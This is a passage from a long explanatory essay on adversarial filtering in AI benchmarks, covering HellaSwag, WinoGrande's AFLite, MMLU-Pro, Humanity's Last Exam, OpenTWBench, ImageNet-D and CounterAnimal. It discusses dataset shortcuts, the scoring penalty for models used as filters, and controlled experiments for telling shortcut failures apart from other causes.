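Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT had scored so well on SWAG. When they trained and tested it on the endings alone, without the event descriptions, it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on complete questions. BERT had detected differences in style that the simple classifiers used to filter the dataset had missed.

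Filtering with a stronger classifier would not have made SWAG a hard test. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the search with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy on SWAG's generated endings levelled off at about 75%. The endings all came from the same weak language model, so too few were convincing, and filtering can't remove a cue that nearly every candidate shares. With endings written by GPT, a better language model from OpenAI, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

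### HellaSwag and its audit

For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. They took the 70,000 questions from video captions and WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. People scored 95.6%, while BERT-Large scored 47.3%.

BERT-Large was still the best model Zellers and colleagues tested on HellaSwag, even though they had used it for the filtering. GPT scored 41.7%, and the best model from SWAG's launch scored 33.3%. Unlike ImageNet-D's surrogates, BERT-Large could score well above zero, because HellaSwag's filter only made the wrong endings harder to distinguish from the right one. They also trained BERT again on the finished questions.

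The human check also made the test easier for BERT, but it was necessary. Before the check, people got only 60% of the video-caption questions right, because many of the endings that fooled BERT were reasonable. Workers flagged these endings for replacement over several rounds, and Zellers and colleagues kept the 25,000 caption questions on which workers agreed most. People got 94% of these right.

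Zellers and colleagues estimated that without better algorithms, a model would need more than 100,000 years of training on one graphics processor to match people. Models came close within about six years of that estimate. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) tested ten models. Judging from their figures, Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, got about 92% right when it could compare all four endings.

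The same model still scored about 70% without the question text. Across the models, 68% of answers stayed the same without it, which Chizhov and colleagues take as evidence that the test doesn't measure commonsense reasoning. But the 68% includes questions that a model got wrong both times. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, gave the same answer to 69% of the questions but got only 43% right both times. A better measure may be the 18% of questions that all ten models answered correctly without the question text.

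Chizhov and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set for flaws, and compared a sample of its judgements with people's. The model flagged utterly implausible wording among the wrong endings of 85% of questions, such as advice to choose "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". It flagged grammar mistakes or typos in the wrong endings of 69% of questions, but in only 24% of right answers. By its count, 8% of questions had more than one correct answer.

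Some sign of this problem was already visible in BERT's own accuracy during filtering, which levelled off at about 40% on WikiHow endings of the length used in HellaSwag. Even the filter could still tell some endings apart. Developers still report HellaSwag scores for new models, including Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, both released in 2025.

### AFLite deletes predictable questions

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, to filter questions written by crowd workers. The method needs no generated answers. Each question is a sentence with a blank and two possible words to fill it. Workers wrote the questions in pairs, with a small change between the two that reverses the answer. In an older example of the format, a trophy won't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, so "it" means the trophy. Changing "large" to "small"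 makes "it" mean the suitcase.

Workers wrote 77,000 questions, and other workers approved 53,000 of them. Sakaguchi and colleagues used 6,000 of those to fine-tune RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and then discarded them. RoBERTa turned each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. AFLite then worked in rounds:

1. Choose 10,000 questions at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict their answers from the embeddings.
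2. Have the classifier predict the answers to all the other questions.
3. Repeat both steps until there are 64 classifiers, each trained on a different random selection.
4. Calculate each question's predictability score.
5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
6. Start a new round with the remaining questions, unless the last one deleted fewer than 500 or fewer than 10,000 are left.

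The predictability score counts only classifiers that didn't train on the question:

predictability score = correct predictions / all predictions

In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers predict the answer to each question. If 40 of them are right, the score is 0.8 and AFLite can delete the question, but if only 30 are right, the score is 0.6 and the question stays.

AFLite cut the 47,000 questions to 12,282. The deleted questions included some in which a positive or negative word pointed to the answer, such as one where the person who climbs only beginner walls is "weak". AFLite sometimes deleted only one question of a pair, so about a third of the remaining questions have no partner. The missing partners weaken a safeguard, because a model that always prefers the same word can get only one question in a pair right.

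RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the finished test, and people scored 94%. But RoBERTa reached that score only because Sakaguchi and colleagues put the deleted questions back into its training data. When it trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it did no better than guessing. When it trained on about 10,000 questions chosen at random from the larger training set, it scored 74.7%. A low score after AFLite can therefore come from filtering the training data as well as from filtering the test.

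WinoGrande is harder than HellaSwag to solve from the answer options alone. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the question text, Gemma 3 12B scored 49.8% on WinoGrande, about chance with two options. They attribute this to the one-word answers, which leave little room for differences in style, so the format may explain the result more than AFLite does.

### How much of the drop comes from shortcuts?

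*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) gives AFLite a theoretical basis. The average predictability score of a set is the simple classifiers' expected accuracy on questions they weren't trained on. The ideal filter would find the subset with the lowest average among those of at least a chosen size. Checking every subset would take far too long, so AFLite repeatedly deletes the highest-scoring examples. It recalculates the scores each round because deleting some examples changes how predictable the others are.

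Le Bras and colleagues first tested AFLite on artificial data with a planted shortcut. They arranged points from two classes in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and gave three-quarters of the points extra features that revealed their class. On the easiest version, AFLite lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, but lowered the accuracy of a classifier that can learn curved boundaries only from 97% to 90.7%. AFLite removed most of the shortcut's benefit but left the real task solvable.

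They then filtered three existing text datasets and ImageNet. The main text dataset was SNLI, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives some results in percent. The middle column is for models trained on a random sample about as large as the filtered training set.

| Dataset and model | Full data | Random sample | After AFLite |
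|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa given only the second sentence | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| SNLI, people | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 79.2 | 68.9 | 50.1 |

Some of RoBERTa's original accuracy on SNLI clearly came from a shortcut, since it scored 72% without the first sentence of each pair, although the answer depends on how the two sentences relate. AFLite filtering cut that score to 48.5%. But human accuracy also fell by 10 points, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may delete examples that are genuinely easy. RoBERTa's embeddings capture meaning as well as style, so a simple classifier trained on them can succeed by using what the sentences mean, which SWAG's classifiers could not do.

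Models trained on filtered data provide better evidence that AFLite weakens shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the third of SNLI that a milder filter kept, then tested it on HANS, where the wording wrongly suggests that the second sentence follows from the first. Its accuracy on HANS's three types of question was 94%, 46% and 39%, compared with 88%, 28% and 22% after training on all of SNLI. Training on a random third of SNLI gave lower scores than either. On two other sets of diagnostic tests, the filtered data made little difference.

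For ImageNet, Le Bras and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B7, a leading image classifier at the time, on a fifth of the training images, then used its embeddings to filter the rest with AFLite. AFLite removed images until 40% of ImageNet was left, with no threshold for how predictable the remaining images could be. It kept more varied pictures, such as a monarch butterfly's cocoon and chickadees in unusual poses.

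EfficientNet-B7's accuracy fell by 20.9 points after filtering. Training on a random 40% of ImageNet lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points, so about 15 points of the drop came from the filter. Le Bras and colleagues don't report human accuracy on the remaining images, so wrong labels could account for some of that drop.

Training on the filtered images also did little for accuracy on ImageNet-A. EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% after training on the filtered images, 8.5% after training on a random 40% of the full set, and 20.6% after training on the full set. Any benefit from removing shortcuts was small compared with the benefit of more data.

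### Filtering only the test questions

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered the test questions but not the training data. They used 18 language models and four datasets: SNLI, the similar MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Each model served as a surrogate, and a separately trained copy of it as a target.

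Phang and colleagues ran AFLite on the training data as usual, and in each round used the same simple classifiers to score the test questions. They deleted every test question that scored at least 0.75, with no limit on the number deleted per round. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test questions.

Stronger surrogates produced harder tests for nearly all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% (chance is about 33%) after filtering with the strongest surrogate, a large version of DeBERTa. The models were still trained on unfiltered data, so selecting the test questions was enough to cause this drop. Most models stayed well above chance on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where the full tests were already harder.

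The models' ranking depended on the surrogate, especially on MNLI and SNLI. This may be because the strongest surrogates left questions on which every model scored little better than chance. With those surrogates, the MNLI scores all lay between 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places.

When the surrogate and the target came from the same pretrained model, nearly all the targets fell in rank, often by several places, and none rose. Luck doesn't explain this, because random changes would have moved some of the lower-ranked models up.

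The filter also tended to keep questions on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test question, and at least three had to agree for it to enter the dataset. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MNLI test, about 91% on the questions deleted in the first round, and 73.2% on those left after filtering with the strongest surrogate. If agreement means the share of the five who chose the recorded label, at least a third of the remaining questions had only a three-to-two majority.

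Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the disputed questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more labels for such questions and asking models to predict how people's answers divide. Marking a model wrong for agreeing with two people out of five is a poor measure of how well it understands language.

Another, smaller test used ANLI and AdversarialQA, whose builders asked people to write examples that would fool a particular model and showed them immediately whether they had succeeded. ANLI uses the same task as SNLI and has three rounds, the first written against BERT-Large and the others against RoBERTa-Large. AdversarialQA has three sets of questions about passages of text, each written against a different model.

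Both tests were hard for every model, and the questions written against stronger models were generally harder. In ANLI's later rounds, most models scored near chance, except the largest versions of DeBERTa, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance. Guessing would score about 33%, so the writers must have found errors that RoBERTa-Large makes consistently. The writers had worked against only two of the 18 models, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about how much this disadvantages a model.

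### Better models or different ones?

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a filtered test can reward models for differing from the surrogate, even if they are no better. A new model can get a high score by making fewer errors than the surrogate, or by making just as many errors, but on questions the filter removed. A developer could try to exploit this by not training on the surrogate's training data.

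Critics also object that filtering narrows what a test covers. If the surrogate handles negation well, for example, few questions about negation will survive, and the test won't reveal that a new model handles it badly.

Phang and colleagues' results support the first objection, since model rankings depended on the surrogate, and models dropped when a related model had done the filtering. The evidence isn't fully independent, because Bowman worked on both papers. The effect also has limits. BERT-Large ranked first on HellaSwag even though it had been the filter.

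The case for filtering is that a saturated test needs harder questions or far more of them. Bowman and Dahl accept this. In their example, a few thousand questions can detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of errors, takes about a hundred times as many. A standard calculation suggests about 12 times as many, because scores near 100% vary less from sample to sample. Even that would require tens of thousands of reliably labeled questions.

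Bowman and Dahl would rather get harder questions by improving how people write and check them. They estimate that 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million, even under optimistic assumptions. Zellers and colleagues prefer to build a new filtered test whenever models solve the old one. That keeps the test hard, but it doesn't answer the objection about coverage. Publishing a sample of the deleted questions would reveal whether a model that does better on the filtered test does worse on the questions that were removed.

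### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* used a process similar to ANLI's, but with expert questions that several leading models had to fail.

Questions with wrong reference answers become more common after filtering, as faulty pictures do in image tests. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer and the models were marked wrong on all of them, those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 sent to reviewers. The reviewers would then have to find the mistakes in material that few people understand.

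Audits suggest that the test's reviewers missed many mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from the published test, 16 of which had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. The auditors had selected text-only questions that require several steps of reasoning, so the rate may not apply to the whole test. They later dropped 11 more questions, some because they were inconsistent or too vague to have a single answer. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which offers a corrected version of the test, cites a July 2025 audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

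A model that answered all 99 physics questions correctly would score only about 84%, and two strong models could differ by several points just because one agreed with more of the wrong answers.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which explains how the company tests and ranks language models, now lists the original exam among its legacy evaluations. The company's current index uses a version called HLE-Diamond.

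## The penalty for models that did the filtering and for their relatives

Under ImageNet-D's rule, every surrogate scores zero because the test set contains only images it got wrong, so nobody would rank a surrogate against other models. Many recent panels use looser rules. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, dropped questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, contains only tasks that fewer than half of its panel solved. Models on such panels can score well above zero and appear on leaderboards next to models that weren't used for filtering, but they are still at a disadvantage because each question they answered correctly was more likely to be removed.

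### Why a member's own vote can't help it

Suppose a panel consists of models A, B, C and D, and the filter keeps an item if fewer than two of them get it right. A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three is right. The filter then keeps the item if A is wrong and drops it if A is right, because A's correct answer brings the total to two.

The table compares this panel with one in which an outside model, E, takes A's seat. Only item 3 is at the threshold.

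| Item | Number right among B, C and D | A | E | Kept when A votes | Kept when E votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | wrong | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | wrong | right | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 | right | wrong | no | yes |
| 4 | 3 | right | right | no | no |

A gets one of two items right (50%) on the test it helped to choose, and two of three (67%) on the test that E helped to choose. Li gives a general formula for this loss:

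loss = [e × s + l × (1 − s)] / n

Here e is the number of items that stay only when the member votes, and l is the number that stay only when the outsider votes. n is the number of items in the member's own test, and s is the member's score on the outsider's test. In the example, e is 0, l is 1, n is 2 and s is 2/3, so the loss is 1/6, or about 17 points. No term can be negative, so a member's vote can't raise its score for any threshold, panel or set of items.

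This holds only if the answers used in the filtering vote are also the ones being scored. If the model answers again, or a related model answers instead, the score can rise or fall. It will still fall if the new answers tend to be wrong on the same items as the old ones.

### How large the penalty is

Li measured the loss using archived results from two language benchmarks, BigCodeBench and MMLU, with 100 random panels of each size. Li replaced each tested member with an outside model and recorded the member's score on the resulting test. As a baseline, Li used the same outside model to replace a different member.

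On BigCodeBench, a model on the filtering panel lost 4.07 points when the panel had 8 members and 0.39 points when it had 96. Doubling the panel roughly halved the loss. On MMLU, the loss was 6.48 points with 8 members and 1.03 with 64, and it fell more slowly while panels were small. A gap of 4 to 6 points can change a model's place on a leaderboard, and panels of eight or fewer are common.

Scoring fresh answers removed most of the penalty, but not all. BigCodeBench gives each task in two formats, one with detailed documentation for the code and one with a short instruction. When panels of eight models used their answers to the first format as votes and Li scored their answers to the second, members lost 1.24 points, compared with 4.05 on the answers used as votes. The loss on fresh answers stayed near one third of the loss on the voting answers for panels of 4 to 64 models, and when Li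 swapped the formats. Both formats use the same tasks, so a weakness on a particular task could easily affect both.

Li also tested models that never voted but had relatives on the panel. One kind of eight-member panel had four models from a single line, and the other kept one of those four and replaced the rest with models of similar ability from other lines. The line's non-voting models scored 0.66 points lower with four relatives on the panel than with one, relative to similar models from unaffected lines. Li found the effect in six of seven lines, and it was under one point in all of them.

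That is a small handicap, and these panels removed only tasks that at least half their members solved. On the released BigCodeBench-Hard, pairs of models changed order about as often as they do on random subsets of the same size. But the effect of relatives may be harder to dilute. In the random panels, other members of a model's line increased its loss by as much as 0.25 points on BigCodeBench and 1.26 on MMLU, and this added loss didn't shrink when the loss from the model's own vote did.

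### Changes of order on MMLU-Pro

Four of the eight models on MMLU-Pro's panel belonged to the Llama-2 line. Li couldn't replay the panel's votes because they aren't available, but found 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 questions in MMLU-Pro by matching their text. Archived MMLU results exist for five of the panel models. On the surviving questions, these five scored on average 1.68 points lower than systems of similar ability would be expected to, given their accuracy on all of MMLU. The shortfall was 5.36 points for Llama-2-13b, 2.02 for Llama-2-7b and about 1 for two others, while Yi-6B scored about a point higher than expected.

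Li then checked whether the filter had changed how the models ranked. Among the five panel models and 70 systems not derived from them, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order on the surviving questions, compared with 16 to 39 on random subsets with the same mix of subjects. However, 31 of the 70 unrelated systems scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the surviving questions, where guessing gives 25%, so their order was largely due to chance. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30%, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than on random subsets.

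The results changed when Li added 79 systems derived from the panel models. The order of 36 pairs now reversed by more than sampling error could explain, and the model that fell behind was always derived from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. Systems derived from Llama-2-7b changed order with unrelated systems in 315 of 770 pairs, compared with 34 to 44 pairs for subsets matched on subject, estimated difficulty and answer key.

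This is what we would expect if filtering penalized relatives of the models that did it, and it agrees with Phang and colleagues' finding that models drop in the rankings when a copy of the same pretrained model does the filtering. But people also reviewed MMLU-Pro's questions after the filter, and the release doesn't distinguish the two kinds of removal, so this isn't proof. The matched subsets were also slightly easier than the real one. Still, someone who fine-tuned Llama-2 and compared it with an unrelated model on MMLU-Pro could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

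### Leaving one model out

Builders usually check a panel by testing models that weren't on it. Parikh and García del Castillo y López grouped ARCH-B's questions by how many of the four panel models had solved them. The panel's failures transferred to other models, which scored 28.65% on questions that no panel model had solved, 41.38% on those that one had solved, and 59.02% on those that two had solved.

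But this doesn't show that panel members and outsiders compete on equal terms. GPT-4.1 was on the panel and still came fourth of 25 models, with 77.97%, but some of its scored answers must differ from the ones used in the panel's vote. During screening, the four panel models gave a total of 565 correct answers to the 354 questions in the final test. In the final scoring, just three of them (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Pixtral Large) gave 645. They must have answered many questions differently the second time, which would remove much of the penalty for being on the panel.

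Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*. They started with 2,665 four-option questions about everyday life in Taiwan and dropped only those that all seven language models in a panel answered correctly, which left 1,696. To test transfer, they repeated the selection with six models at a time and scored the seventh on the remaining questions. The table gives scores in percent for the six models they list. The last column is the difference between each model's scores with and without its own vote in the selection.

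| Model | All questions | Questions chosen by the other six | Average of those six | Final test | Loss from own vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9 | 75.4 | 54.7 | 74.6 | 0.8 |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9 | 61.3 | 56.2 | 59.0 | 2.3 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9 | 56.1 | 57.2 | 54.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 3.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 54.2 | 57.1 | 51.8 | 2.4 |
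| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2 | 52.9 | 54.7 | 46.9 | 6.0 |

Four of the six models scored within 3 points of the models that chose the questions. Mistral-Large scored 20.7 points above them, but it was also far ahead on the full set. Huang and colleagues conclude that the selection transfers to mid-ranked models with almost no bias.

The own-vote losses are separate, and they are largest for the weakest model. Llama-3.3-70B failed 191 questions that every other panel member passed. Those questions are in the final test because of its vote, and it got all of them wrong. Mistral-Large failed only 17 questions that every other member passed.

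This rule can't change the order of the seven panel models, because each had answered all 969 discarded questions correctly and so lost the same number of correct answers. Comparisons with models outside the panel are less reliable. On the full set, Gemma-4-31B, a panel model, scored 73.9%, and Qwen3.8-27B, which was not on the panel, scored 72.0%. Both scored 59.0% on the final test. Gemma-4-31B lost its 1.9-point lead, about 50 questions, because the discarded questions included about 50 that Qwen3.8-27B had missed and none that Gemma-4-31B had missed. Huang and colleagues, however, take the tie as a sign that the filter preserved the ranking.

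The intended difficulty didn't last long either. When Huang and colleagues fixed the panel on August 24, 2026, its models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the final test. By October 14, 22 of the 108 models on their leaderboard scored above that range, with the best at 91.6%. Huang and colleagues estimate that the range held for about six weeks. After that, the questions still separated models well, so they remained useful for ranking.

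### Are other CLIP models at a disadvantage on ImageNet-D?

Three of ImageNet-D's four surrogates were CLIP models, a larger share than in the panels where Li drew half the members from one line of models. ImageNet-D's filter was also stricter, removing an image if even one surrogate answered correctly. Both features could put other CLIP models at a disadvantage.

The published scores don't directly show this penalty, since the networks trained on ImageNet scored even lower than the CLIP targets. The filter could still have lowered the CLIP models' scores more, if their lead was much bigger on the unfiltered pool. The networks trained on ImageNet also had one relative among the surrogates, the ResNet50, while CLIP had three.

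Based on the error correlations in *Hidden Clones*, filtering with a surrogate from the target's own family could lower the target's score by about 12 points more than filtering with a surrogate from another family. However, those correlations come from different models and tasks.

A surrogate that scored zero during filtering can also score higher when someone else tests it on the same images. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, report 17.6% accuracy for CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet-D's background images. This appears to be the same model that served as a surrogate and failed on every one of those images during filtering. Different label wording or a shorter list of labels could explain the change. The new score is close to those of the two smaller CLIP models that were not used for filtering (18.73% and 20.64%), so a reader would have no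 reason to suspect that this model was used to choose the images.

### CounterAnimal

Both of ImageNet-A's surrogate models were trained on ImageNet. CLIP gained a reputation for robustness by doing well on tests of this kind. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that such tests mainly capture the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. They built CounterAnimal to capture CLIP's weaknesses instead, and found that ImageNet-trained models did better on it.

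The researchers collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then measured the accuracy of one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the LAION400M collection of captioned web images, on each background. They kept an animal if accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. Photographs with the background where CLIP did best went into the easy group, and those with the background where it did worst went into the hard group. For example, CLIP correctly identified 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass. The final test has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

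This method is less strict than removing every photograph that CLIP gets right, since each group includes both successes and failures. But CLIP's accuracy determined which animals and backgrounds were used, so it had to drop sharply between the groups. The table gives selected results in percent.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
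| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION2B | 72.94 | 48.74 | 24.20 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's data | 69.13 | 45.62 | 23.51 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION400M | 73.11 | 52.17 | 20.94 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp1B | 80.36 | 64.24 | 16.12 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.37 | 56.12 | 17.25 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.84 | 64.36 | 15.48 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 |

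The CLIP model that chose the groups has the largest drop, and changing only its training data reduces the drop by 6 to 8 points. For this reason, Wang and colleagues leave out models that share the selecting model's architecture or training data when they study the effect of scale. But every CLIP model is related to the selecting model in some way, while the ImageNet-trained networks did not learn from captions as it did.

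The remaining gap between the two groups of models also depends on which models are compared. CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION2B and VGG-11 do about equally well on the easy photographs, but CLIP's drop is 7 points larger. CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp1B drops only 0.6 points more than the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold after adjusting for easy-group accuracy, and the ImageNet-trained networks do have smaller drops in these pairs. But their advantage is often much smaller than the raw drops suggest, and some of it may come from using CLIP as the surrogate. Using an ImageNet-trained network to choose the groups would test this. If CLIP models then had the smaller drops, the ranking would mostly reflect which model chose the groups.

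The groups also differ in ways other than background. Rubinstein and colleagues cut the animals out of the photographs, placed them on plain grey and enlarged them. The drop for CLIP ViT-L/14 shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained without the original backgrounds. They used the correct label to pick the best cut-out for each photograph, but picking automatically without the label gave almost the same drop, 8.8 points. With AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes both the whole photograph and the animal's outline as input, the drop shrank only from 17.0 points to 15.2.

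Backgrounds therefore affect CLIP's accuracy, but the hard photographs are also harder for other reasons. For example, an animal in a tree may be further away or in an unusual pose. Choosing the background with the lowest accuracy selects for all these causes.

### Larger panels, mixed panels and separate scoring

Li's measurements show that a larger panel dilutes each member's vote, but this applies only under a majority rule. If one correct answer is enough to remove an item, as in ImageNet-D, every member scores zero on the items that remain, regardless of the panel's size.

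Drawing a panel from several model lines spreads the penalty among more relatives. When Li replaced three of the four related models on a panel with models from other lines, the related models outside the panel gained 0.66 points, while models from the newly added lines mostly lost between 0.05 and 0.26. Li did not test whether the resulting ranking was more accurate. A mix of strong and weak models may also measure difficulty better. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, estimated the difficulty of 35,550 questions from the answers of 30 language models, and found that a pool of mixed sizes made 83% fewer extreme misjudgements than pools of similar-sized models. For an image test, a panel with one CLIP model, one network trained on ImageNet labels and one trained without labels would clearly be better than three CLIP models and a ResNet50.

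The surest way to remove the own-vote penalty is to choose items with some models and score only others. But builders want strong surrogates, and readers usually want to see the strongest models on the leaderboard. A builder can meet both needs by splitting the models into two halves and making two tests, each with items chosen using one half and scored on the other. Models from different halves then can't be compared directly, because they took different tests. Relatives also need to be in the same half, as the Llama-2 descendants on MMLU-Pro show. Dividing models by owner may not achieve this, since many companies release models built on another company's.

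Selecting items of middling difficulty keeps scores away from guessing level, where most of the rank changes among unrelated models on MMLU-Pro occurred. It doesn't remove the own-vote penalty if the rule only drops easy items, because Li's formula applies at any threshold. A rule that also drops items nobody solves can offset some of the penalty. Suppose a panel of four keeps items that one or two members solve. An item that only A solves stays in the test because A got it right, so A's vote can help A's score. Such a rule would also discard many mislabelled images, but it would discard the hardest valid ones too.

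Publishing every surrogate's answer to every item would let readers measure the penalty. For OpenTWBench, the published totals were enough to work out how much each model's vote had lowered its own score, because the rule was simple. For ImageNet-D, a reader with the full record could remove one CLIP surrogate from the panel, rebuild the test from the images that fooled the other three, and score the removed model on it. The record would have to cover the discarded images too, because they include any image that only the removed model classified correctly. Li also asks builders to state which line each surrogate belongs to, how the rule treats ties, and whether the scored answers are the same ones used in the vote.

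## Testing whether a failure comes from a shortcut

A model relies on a shortcut if changing only the cue changes its answer. CLIP labelled ImageNet-D's picture of a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks". To test whether the pool caused this mistake, a researcher would need a second picture of the same bench, at the same size and from the same angle, in a place that doesn't suggest swimming. If CLIP labels that picture "bench", the pool caused the mistake. A filtered set contains only the first picture, so researchers have to make the second, and making it can change more than the cue.

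### Redrawing as a control

The simplest method is to replace the strange background in each kept picture's prompt with a neutral one and generate new pictures. The model will do better on these, but only partly because of the background. A diffusion model generates a different bench each time, even from the same prompt. Some of the original benches fooled the model only because they came out at an odd angle or half under water. New pictures would usually be easier whatever the background, which is another case of regression to the mean.

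To test whether failures come from a background shortcut, a researcher can redraw every picture twice, once with the original prompt and once with a neutral background. In an invented example, a filter keeps 1,000 pictures of objects in strange places, all of which fooled a model. The model is fooled by 300 of the pictures redrawn with the original prompts and 100 of those redrawn with neutral backgrounds.

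So 700 of the failures did not recur when the pictures were redrawn from the same prompts. Another 200, the difference between the two redrawn sets, are attributable to the background. The last 100 have another cause, such as an object that is hard to recognise anywhere. Someone who compared the neutral pictures directly with the originals would have blamed the background for 900 failures.

The 200 is a net figure: perhaps 230 objects fail only in the strange setting and 30 fail only in the neutral one. With 1,000 pictures in each set, its margin of error is about plus or minus 34. The background may also have contributed to the 700, because redrawing changes the pool as well as the bench, and one particular pool may have been unusually misleading. Drawing each prompt ten times would help by giving a failure rate for every combination of object and background.

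Both redrawn sets need the same human check as the original pictures. If the diffusion model left out the object in 5% of the strange settings but only 1% of the neutral ones, missing objects alone would account for 40 of the 200 failures.

For ImageNet-D, the failure rate on the first redrawn set can be compared with 4.21%, the share of background pictures in the pool that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified. If the model failed on the kept pictures only because of chance in how each one was generated, it would fail on about 4% of new pictures from the same prompts. A much higher rate would show that certain combinations of object and background are consistently hard for it.

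### The plate in the grass

An uncontrolled comparison can be very misleading. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass". A classifier trained on ImageNet got only 2% of the resulting pictures right, which made it look as if grass severely reduced the classifier's accuracy on plates.

Stable Diffusion almost always draws plates empty, even when the prompt doesn't mention grass, while the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. Vendrow and colleagues therefore used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the diffusion model from example pictures. They learned one word for each ImageNet class and used it in the prompt in place of the class name, so that the generated plates looked like ImageNet's. The classifier got 90% of these plates right in general, 75% when they were on grass, and 6% when the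 prompt asked for empty plates. The researchers also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and on grass, to confirm that emptiness was the problem.

Grass therefore caused a drop of about 15 points, and the missing food caused a drop of 84. The classifier relied on food to recognize plates, which is a shortcut because an empty plate is still a plate. The first experiment had seemed to reveal a different shortcut. Redrawing the plates with a neutral background would have exposed this misdiagnosis, because the classifier would still have failed.

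ImageNet-D's prompts also use plain class names, so some of its failures could have hidden causes like this one. Such failures can't be common in the whole pool for CLIP ViT-L/14, which classified around 94% of it correctly, but the filter would have kept them.

### What ImageNet-D's mistakes look like

Zhang and colleagues show several wrong answers that match the background. Besides the bench in the pool, they show a plunger on a badminton court that CLIP labelled "tennis racket". We would expect these mistakes from a model that uses the background to guess the object.

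Selected examples can't show how common such mistakes are. To count them, a researcher could have CLIP label each of the 468 backgrounds with no object in it. If it labels an empty pool "swimming trunks", its answer for the bench came from the pool. The researcher could then count how many of the 3,764 background pictures received the same label as their empty background. Repeating the count with the backgrounds randomly shuffled would show how often labels match by coincidence.

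Zhang and colleagues also used CLIP to find the ImageNet photographs most similar to pictures in ImageNet-D. In the examples they show, the closest photographs have a similar background, or an object that goes with it, but not the labelled object. They count this as a failure to find the correct neighbours.

This is weaker evidence than the wrong labels. CLIP summarises the whole picture, and a person asked for the photograph most like a bench in a pool might also pick another pool. CLIP had also misclassified all of these pictures, so it isn't surprising that their nearest neighbours show other objects. It would help to repeat the search with pool pictures that CLIP classified correctly. If their neighbours shared the background just as often, the shared backgrounds would do little to explain why CLIP misclassified the others.

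### Fine-tuning on the easy pictures

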